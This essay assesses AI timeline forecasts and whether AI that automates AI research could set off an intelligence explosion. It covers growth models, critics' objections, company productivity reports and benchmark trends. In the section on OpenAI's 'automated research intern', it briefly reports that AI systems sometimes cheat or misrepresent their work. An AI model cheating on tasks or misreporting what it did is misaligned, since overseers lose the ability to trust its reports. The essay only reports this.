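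The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a more demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed.

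| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of AI abilities rather than a single AGI milestone. The first is the ability to do all of an AI company's programming. The group bases much of its forecast on AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. An AI system could reach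 the programming milestone without being able to do everything a person can, so a date for that milestone could not simply replace Kurzweil's date.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is unremarkable if human-level AI means passing a Turing test and a few other examinations. If it means expertise in thousands of fields, as he has said more recently, the closest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, and his date is about two decades earlier than the median forecasts for it. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress, so its later dates deserve some caution. These forecasts cannot confirm one another, because the forecasters are mostly looking at the same AI systems.

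### Being right about the date and about the cause

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 could come true for reasons other than the ones he gave. One reader of the 2019 assessment offered a small example. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most lessons would take place remotely, and volunteers judged both predictions false for 2019. In 2020 they came true in many places because of a pandemic rather than the technological progress he had described.

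Kurzweil's clearest miss on AI is his 2006 forecast that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's regions within about twenty years. That time has passed and they have not done so, and the leading AI systems of 2026 did not come from reverse-engineering the brain. Their neural networks are loosely based on the brain, in that many simple connected units can learn, but engineers found the successful designs mostly by experiment.

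Developers also obtained their computing power differently from how Kurzweil described. His curve showed how much computing $1,000 would buy, but companies have trained the leading systems with budgets many thousands of times larger. Cheaper chips and a rapid rise in spending both made this possible, but spending depends on investors' confidence and cannot grow much faster than the economy for ever. If AI reaches human level in 2029, it will be partly because companies chose to spend more, which his curve did not predict.

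Kurzweil's emphasis on computing has held up much better. Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, but the networks became powerful only when computers were fast enough to train large ones. A forecaster in 1999 who ignored the brain scans and expected cheap computing to make old ideas work would have done well. That supports using computing power as a guide to AI progress, but it does not establish how much ability each further doubling will bring. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports a dispute over diminishing returns in AI research.

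## Can AI that improves AI produce runaway growth?

Whether Good's intelligence explosion could happen depends on how quickly returns diminish. Good assumed that gains in ability would outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements. Later researchers have worked out what would have to be true for him to be right.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A be a measure of what AI systems can do. Ord starts from an equation in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

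dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

The left-hand side is how fast A increases, k is a constant, and the exponent r describes how strongly current ability contributes to further progress.

| r | Speed of increase after A doubles | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | a straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as fast | in proportion to the square of time |
| 1 | twice as fast | exponential |
| 2 | 4 times as fast | infinite at a finite date |

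When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and when r is exactly 1, all doublings take the same time. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The function 1/(1 − t) solves the equation for r = 2, but r can be much closer to 1 and still have this effect. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and all of them together take about fifteen times as long as the first. Kurzweil's preferred equation, with A log A on the right, falls in the narrow range where growth is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time.

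The exponent can be derived from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described the growth of knowledge with the equation

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.41 times as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

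The result can change if AI systems do the research. Suppose A measures their efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing power, C. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If computing power is constant, this is the equation Ord started from, with r = 1 + λ − β. Its solution reaches infinity whenever λ is greater than β.

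For example, let λ be 0.5 and β be 0.3. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, and they do 1.41 times as much useful research. But ideas are harder to find, so the same research yields only 0.81 times the percentage improvement it did before. Multiplying the two gives 1.15, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent with each doubling. If β is 0.8 instead, the second factor is 0.57, the product is 0.81, and growth slows.

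In this model, the number of researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### How long each round takes

In the equations, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research the steps can last months or years, and he calls the length of one step the generation time.

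Whether A grows continuously or in steps makes a great difference. In the equation dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, if A starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. Suppose instead that A grows in steps, increasing by A<sup>2</sup> at the end of every unit of time. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is extremely fast growth, but A is only 2 when the continuous equation reaches infinity. It is also finite at every later date, because there have been only finitely many steps, each adding a finite amount.

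A mathematical singularity therefore requires infinitely many steps before a fixed date, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but generation times of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their total eventually passes any number. The improvements must also add up to more than any fixed limit. Adding 1 at each step is enough, but gains that halve each time are not.

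Ord proves that both conditions are necessary and together sufficient, so enormous gains at each step can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to make chips may take decades, and improving the main training process may take months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes the system good at research.

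### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which the steps do shrink fast enough. Suppose AI systems do all the work needed to keep doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI systems twice as fast, so they finish the next one in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, so computer speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

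A second case adds the assumption that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories and tests cannot go any faster. The table compares both cases with a steady doubling every two years, with all speeds shown as multiples of the starting speed.

| Year | Solomonoff's example | With a three-month minimum | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
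| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 8 |

The minimum removes the singularity. Growth from then on is exponential, but with four doublings a year, speed still multiplies by sixteen every year. Anyone who had ruled out such rapid growth because infinite growth is mathematically impossible would be badly wrong about year six.

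Ord expects a real explosion, if one happens, to follow a similar course. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as generation times fell, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He also points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year and many of the same dangers, without changing the shape of the curve.

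### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. Believers in such an explosion usually expect machines to become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, which would require growth to be both fast and sustained. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

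One model he criticizes, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, calculates AI's rate of improvement by dividing the effort applied to improving it by the difficulty of doing so. Bostrom assumed that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and difficulty falls in inverse proportion to it, which gives r = 2. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom based the falling difficulty on his supposition that computing capacity had historically doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort.

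Thorstad shows that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. Research productivity has fallen in other fields too. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the research problems themselves, so handing them to machines will not remove it.

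This is a good answer to Bostrom, but the semiconductor figures are not evidence against an explosion. An eighteenfold increase is slightly more than four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew with the transistor count, their workforce would have doubled as many times, when about four doublings were enough to keep up the pace. In the equation, λ was much larger than β. This comparison overstates the programs' advantage, because part of the extra spending went on equipment, which more programs could not have replaced.

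For AI research, the numbers are much less certain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) was written by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It uses estimates of the ratio λ/β from three areas of the field. This ratio has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the range of plausible values extends below 1.

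They average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress, whereas duplicated effort would make the gain less than double. Computing power was growing quickly while the field was hiring, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computing. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the ratio look too high.

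On these averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it is now. Less than two months later, software quality becomes infinite, which Chan and colleagues accept is impossible. The equation must therefore fail at some point in those 19 months, and the available data don't show whether it would fail before or after progress became ten times as fast.

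### Bottlenecks and limits

One necessary step that does not speed up can also hold back a whole research process, as in Amdahl's law. Thorstad thinks it implausible that companies could make mining, power generation and factory construction thousands of times more efficient overnight. The usual reply is that an explosion driven by software would need no new factories.

Software research is also limited by computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to test new ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available imply that software alone could not produce an explosion if these experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have to. Small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, but some methods show their value only in very large systems.

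Long training runs limit how quickly one AI system can follow another. A run can take three months or more, but if progress sped up tenfold from its present pace, systems would become twice as good about every two weeks. To keep up that pace when every improvement required a new three-month run, each system would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last. Developers can avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, but it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

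Thorstad also points to physical limits. For example, transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom. Ord agrees that progress must level off at some point, and adds limits that could apply sooner, such as the best that neural networks can do or the information in training data. These limits would prevent an intelligence explosion only if they were close to current capabilities. A limit that allowed a thousandfold improvement would leave room for ten doublings, which would take less than four years at 4.5 months each, even if progress didn't accelerate.

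Walsh also argues from the theory of computation that faster machines cannot solve every problem. Some problems require a number of steps that doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Other problems have no general method of solution, however fast the computer. This is a sound argument against a machine that can solve everything, but a weaker one against AI that improves AI research, because engineers rarely need perfect solutions. Walsh himself notes that AI mostly relies on methods that give good answers without guaranteeing the best ones.

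### More computing power without more intelligence

Thorstad says that computing power has grown exponentially without an exponential rise in performance. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially more computing brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. Transistor counts in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

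The chess result depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises steadily while its odds grow exponentially, and Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer either measure. Walsh had raised the same problem about exponential growth in intelligence.

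A mathematical singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But other changes of scale can remove it. Ord gives the example of a machine whose average time between mistakes becomes infinite on a certain date. The same machine's share of correct answers would reach 100 percent, which is possible. An infinite average time between mistakes would mean the machine was perfectly reliable at certain tasks, but it might still lack other abilities.

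Walsh considers one of the strongest arguments against a singularity to be that intelligence at a task differs from the ability to improve that intelligence. Learning to recognise speech does not teach a program to design better learning methods. People, too, find it much easier to learn a skill than to get better at learning in general. Walsh added in 2016 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had not improved itself and that people had made every advance in its methods.

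The distinction is still correct, but AI systems now work on AI research. Klainerman, though sceptical of an explosion, describes two examples. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests better algorithms, including some that its developers use to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes its own code, and some of the changes make it better at making further changes.

### Whether optimisation can find new concepts

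Klainerman does not think these systems are close to sustaining their own improvement, and he compares the problem to attempts to create life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but not a cell in which the components sustain one another. Reactions that work separately may stop working when chemists combine them.

The comparison is useful because AI's success at separate tasks does not guarantee that it could run a whole research programme without people. But a cell that cannot sustain itself dies, whereas AI research already continues with people involved. Companies can therefore hand tasks to AI one at a time and see how the pace of research changes, without having to start the process from nothing.

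More fundamentally, he doubts that optimisation can produce new concepts, such as those of calculus. He expects that humans will still have to make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas for the foreseeable future. He also argues that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to a new idea. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. At a mathematics congress that July, he predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible.

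Natural selection is a counterexample to the most general form of the objection, that optimisation cannot lead to new concepts. It selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced brains that invented calculus. That took an extremely long time, so the example does not show that companies can achieve something similar soon.

An acceleration may not need new concepts at first, either. In Ord's model, AI researchers only have to make existing systems more efficient, which often takes many small changes that a computer can test. If Klainerman is right, the acceleration would slow when those changes ran out. It could still be very large before then, and nobody knows how many such changes remain.

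### What AI companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Chan and colleagues; Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about themselves. Outsiders have not confirmed any of the figures in the table.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
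|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
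| Anthropic | How often AI made a better research decision than a human researcher | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running AI for internal programming | 100 times as large after six months, reported in July 2026 |

All five figures rose quickly, but none measures how fast AI itself improved. Engineers can add eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Anthropic also used its own models to judge how much of the work AI had done, so its figure of 26 percent depends partly on the systems being measured. Even if that figure is exact, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast if AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The true speedup may be larger, since AI also helps people with their share.

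In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and choosing the right problem is a large part of research. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's latest model still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

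### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it would be necessary but not sufficient for a software-driven explosion.

Their calculation follows one trip around the feedback loop. They estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes AI algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. A 1 percent efficiency gain raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that rise has to increase research effort by at least another 1 percent, so a gain of one full point has to increase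 it by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

The best available figure is lower, at about 9 percent per point. It comes from a fourfold productivity gain, compounded over the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company estimated in a survey that its AI made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that it had made little difference in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

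This conclusion is the best estimate so far, but it rests on uncertain numbers. If AI had made the engineers only twice as productive, the result would be about 4 percent per point, far below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three. If that estimate is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the engineers' figure would exceed it.

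An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI made the engineers 1.4 times as productive as they were at the start over the first eight points, and four times as productive by the end of the last eight. The average gain is still 9 percent per point, but the gain over the second half is about 14 percent per point, very close to the threshold. To find out whether the gain has risen like this, companies would have to measure how much each new model adds to their research and publish the results.

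Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's paper for this, so their statement is not independent evidence. They do make their own estimate of how much research full automation would make possible. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, per day, and an AI system uses roughly half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than present ones, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even two million would be far more than the thousands that leading companies employ.

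Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until no further improvement is possible. For instance, if the basic software that runs calculations on a chip is already half as efficient as possible, AI can at most double its efficiency. Ord cautions more generally that growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third looks like the approach to a singularity, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching one. He would like companies to report their generation times, because these would show how much further the steps could shrink.

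An acceleration could also be narrow, as Narayanan suggested. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all economically valuable work. But if the narrow research led to systems that could learn efficiently from experience, as people do, the acceleration could spread to other work.

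## Has AI progress been smooth or sudden?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, measurements of AI systems should show it. People interpret those measurements very differently, partly because they disagree about how unusual a sudden jump would be.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has added 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in 5 years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it.

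The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress. Only 14 of these jumps were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, which occurred in 12 of the trends. The table shows some of the cases, including two from AI.

| Measure | Event | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight of explosive | Nuclear weapons | about 7,000 |
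| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | A new compound, 1987 | 140 |
| Cotton cleaned per person per day | Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | 10 to 25 |
| Rating of the best chess program | None between 1984 and 2018 | under 10 |
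| Errors in recognising images | The neural network AlexNet, 2012 | under 10 |

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is something like an upper limit for technology in general.

Whether a technology jumped often depends on what people measure. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. The telegraph made messages faster, yet telecommunications capacity, measured as bandwidth times distance, never gained ten years' worth of progress at once between 1840 and 2015. Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as a building's height. At least one jump appeared in 13 of 16 such trends, compared with 2 of 6 trends in measures closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because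 a designer can push one feature to an extreme at the expense of the others.

The answer also depends on which curve people use to extend past progress. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend shaped like 1/(1 − t).

### From other technologies to AI

Shah and colleagues take their base rate from this study. They start by expecting no large jumps in AI, because such jumps were uncommon in other technologies that people worked hard to improve, and then ask whether anything about AI should change that expectation.

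The base rate is less reassuring than it looks, because measuring jumps in years means that a fast-moving field needs a much larger advance to register one. A quantity that doubles every six months would have to be about a million times higher than expected to be ten years ahead of trend. An AI system could arrive two years ahead of trend and surprise everyone without counting as a jump by AI Impacts' definition.

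Direct evidence about AI is more useful, and Shah and colleagues collect several studies from 2024. Owen found that scores averaged over many tasks can be forecast to within 20 percentage points when developers use ten times as much computing power. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues compared many families of models on eight standard tests and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences in their scores. The most important factor, which resembles general competence, rose smoothly as computing power increased 100,000-fold.

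These results support the view that general ability improves continuously. But with an error of 20 points, a developer who expected a model to succeed half the time might find that it succeeded 70 percent of the time.

Shah and colleagues find one objection most compelling, that some abilities may appear only above a threshold. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, starts to beat ordinary prompting only in sufficiently large models. But average performance with this method improves smoothly as models grow, so the threshold is the point where one smooth curve overtakes another. From there, the best available result improves faster without jumping. Shah and colleagues add that other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely jump. That argument is reasonable for thresholds in general, but it provides little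 evidence about a threshold that would speed up research itself.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described some abilities of language models as "emergent", meaning that large models had them but small models didn't, so nobody could predict them by extending the small models' results. On some tasks, adding computing power made almost no difference up to a certain point, then improved performance sharply.

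Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring produced most of these leaps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, most of the possible leaps appeared under all-or-nothing scores, either multiple choice or an exact match with the right answer. When Schaeffer's team switched to scores that gave partial credit, performance rose more smoothly and predictably.

To see how this can happen, suppose a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins the answer, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The last column of the table shows how many steps a model could complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake.

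| Accuracy at each step | Chance of getting all ten right | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

All three columns describe the same four models. Accuracy at each step seems to level off. The chance of getting all ten steps right stays near zero, rises sharply and then levels off. The number of steps grows about tenfold with each row. A researcher who tested only the models with 50 and 99 percent accuracy would see that chance jump from almost zero to 90 percent.

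Ruan and colleagues pointed to this problem of missing models, which can make even smooth progress look abrupt when a study uses only five models to cover an enormous range of computing power. Their method accurately predicted abilities that Wei's team had classified as emergent. In 2024 Schaeffer's team found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a 40 percent chance will choose it if every wrong answer has less, but not if one of them has 45 percent.

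Some leaps were real, but Shah and colleagues found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent in one step. They looked for such leaps because these would be the most dangerous. Examples include GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had chosen because language models handled it badly. Each leap came with an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. On most tasks where emergence had been reported, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points.

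This work shows that an ability can appear suddenly without any sudden change inside the model. But the jump is still real for anyone who needs all ten steps to succeed. A hacker who has to get past ten defences gains very little when a model's accuracy at each one rises from 50 to 70 percent, but a great deal when it rises from 90 to 99 percent. Defenders could forecast the second gain only if they already knew how many steps the attack required and were measuring the model's accuracy on each step separately.

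### A steady index with one bend

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The table lists models at or near the top of the index. The last column gives the average gain since the model in the row above.

| Model | Released | Index score | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 7 |
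| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 15 |

The pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and has since stayed near its new level. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without this training have gained 6. The first reasoning models came out five months after the estimated change, so the dates don't match exactly. Still, a faster-improving type of model seems to have overtaken a slower-improving one, much as chain-of-thought prompting overtook ordinary prompting.

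The step from o1-mini to o1 is the closest thing to a jump in this series. The score rose by 6 points in three months, and the two models' margins of error do not overlap. At the old rate of 8 points a year, the same gain would have taken nine months. That puts o1 about six months ahead of the trend, short of the ten years AI Impacts requires to record a jump.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress can matter more than a single jump. Rising by 15 points a year instead of 8 adds an extra 7 points every year, and the first 7 are already more than the step to o1. The superconductor of 1987 also brought a faster rate. It came 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and record temperatures then began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

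An average over many tests is bound to be smoother than most of the individual tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, has 167. At 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress. Epoch AI also cautions that it measured the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

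Ordinary office work is one such area. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. A smooth rise in the index is therefore good evidence about progress on tests like those in it, but much weaker evidence about how smoothly AI is becoming useful.

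### Task lengths beyond the reach of the test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The first four figures in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the others are later estimates.

| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
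| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, task length doubled about every four and a half months. In January, METR itself calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, against about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration in this series to October 2024, so task lengths and the Capabilities Index both began rising faster in the same year. The two measures are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same models and both include a lot of programming.

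The ten-step calculation suggests why task lengths might double regularly. If models halve their error rate at regular intervals, the number of steps they have a 50% chance of completing doubles at the same intervals. Real tasks are more complicated, because an AI agent can notice a mistake and correct it.

METR can no longer measure the newest models well. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. METR's margin of error for that model runs from 5 hours to 66, a range of almost four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace. One of METR's researchers wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy". METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so from the spring of 2026 on, a sudden leap or a slowdown might not show up in this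 series.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Harder tasks would help, but finding out how long each one takes requires paying skilled people to work on it for days or weeks.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the series is misleading for another reason. A test that a computer can mark has to use tidy tasks with clear answers, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he examines OpenAI's figures on its internal research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's trend would predict. The figures cover only four months at one company, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic.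 But they concern the kind of work that would have to speed up for AI research to become self-accelerating, so they are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than another high test score.

### From half a percent to 63 percent in six months

Results on single tests can be far more sudden. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, places an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on 24 July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

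OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 99.9 percent instead. Both results are for the same model on the same day, but they used different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The foundation obtained 62.7 percent with a standard harness that does not favour any company, and it uses this figure to compare models. It obtained 99.9 percent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The difference shows how much good software can add to a model's score, but it is not progress over time.

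Even the like-for-like rise looks abrupt only on some scales. Treated as chances of success, the scores give odds of 1 to 199 in March, about 3 to 7 in July and 5 to 3 in September. The odds multiplied by about 86 in the first four months and by about 4 in the next six weeks, which is close to tripling every month in both periods. The three points would lie nearly on a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of the odds.

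This is a neat result, but it rests on only three points, and nobody was plotting that line in March. It is open to Yudkowsky's complaint that someone can always find a straight line afterwards. Anyone who had seen only the 0.50 percent would have had no good way to know whether the test would last six months or six years.

The change of harness is the better example of a real jump. On the same scale, it equalled nearly six months of improvement at that pace, and it required no new model. Shah and colleagues note that many studies of emergence keep the surrounding software fixed to isolate the effect of scale. Such studies can find smooth progress and miss jumps of this kind. However, the gain was confined to one test, and Astra's score on Epoch's index is close to the earlier trend.

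### Twice the speed at Anthropic

The newest evidence of a further acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

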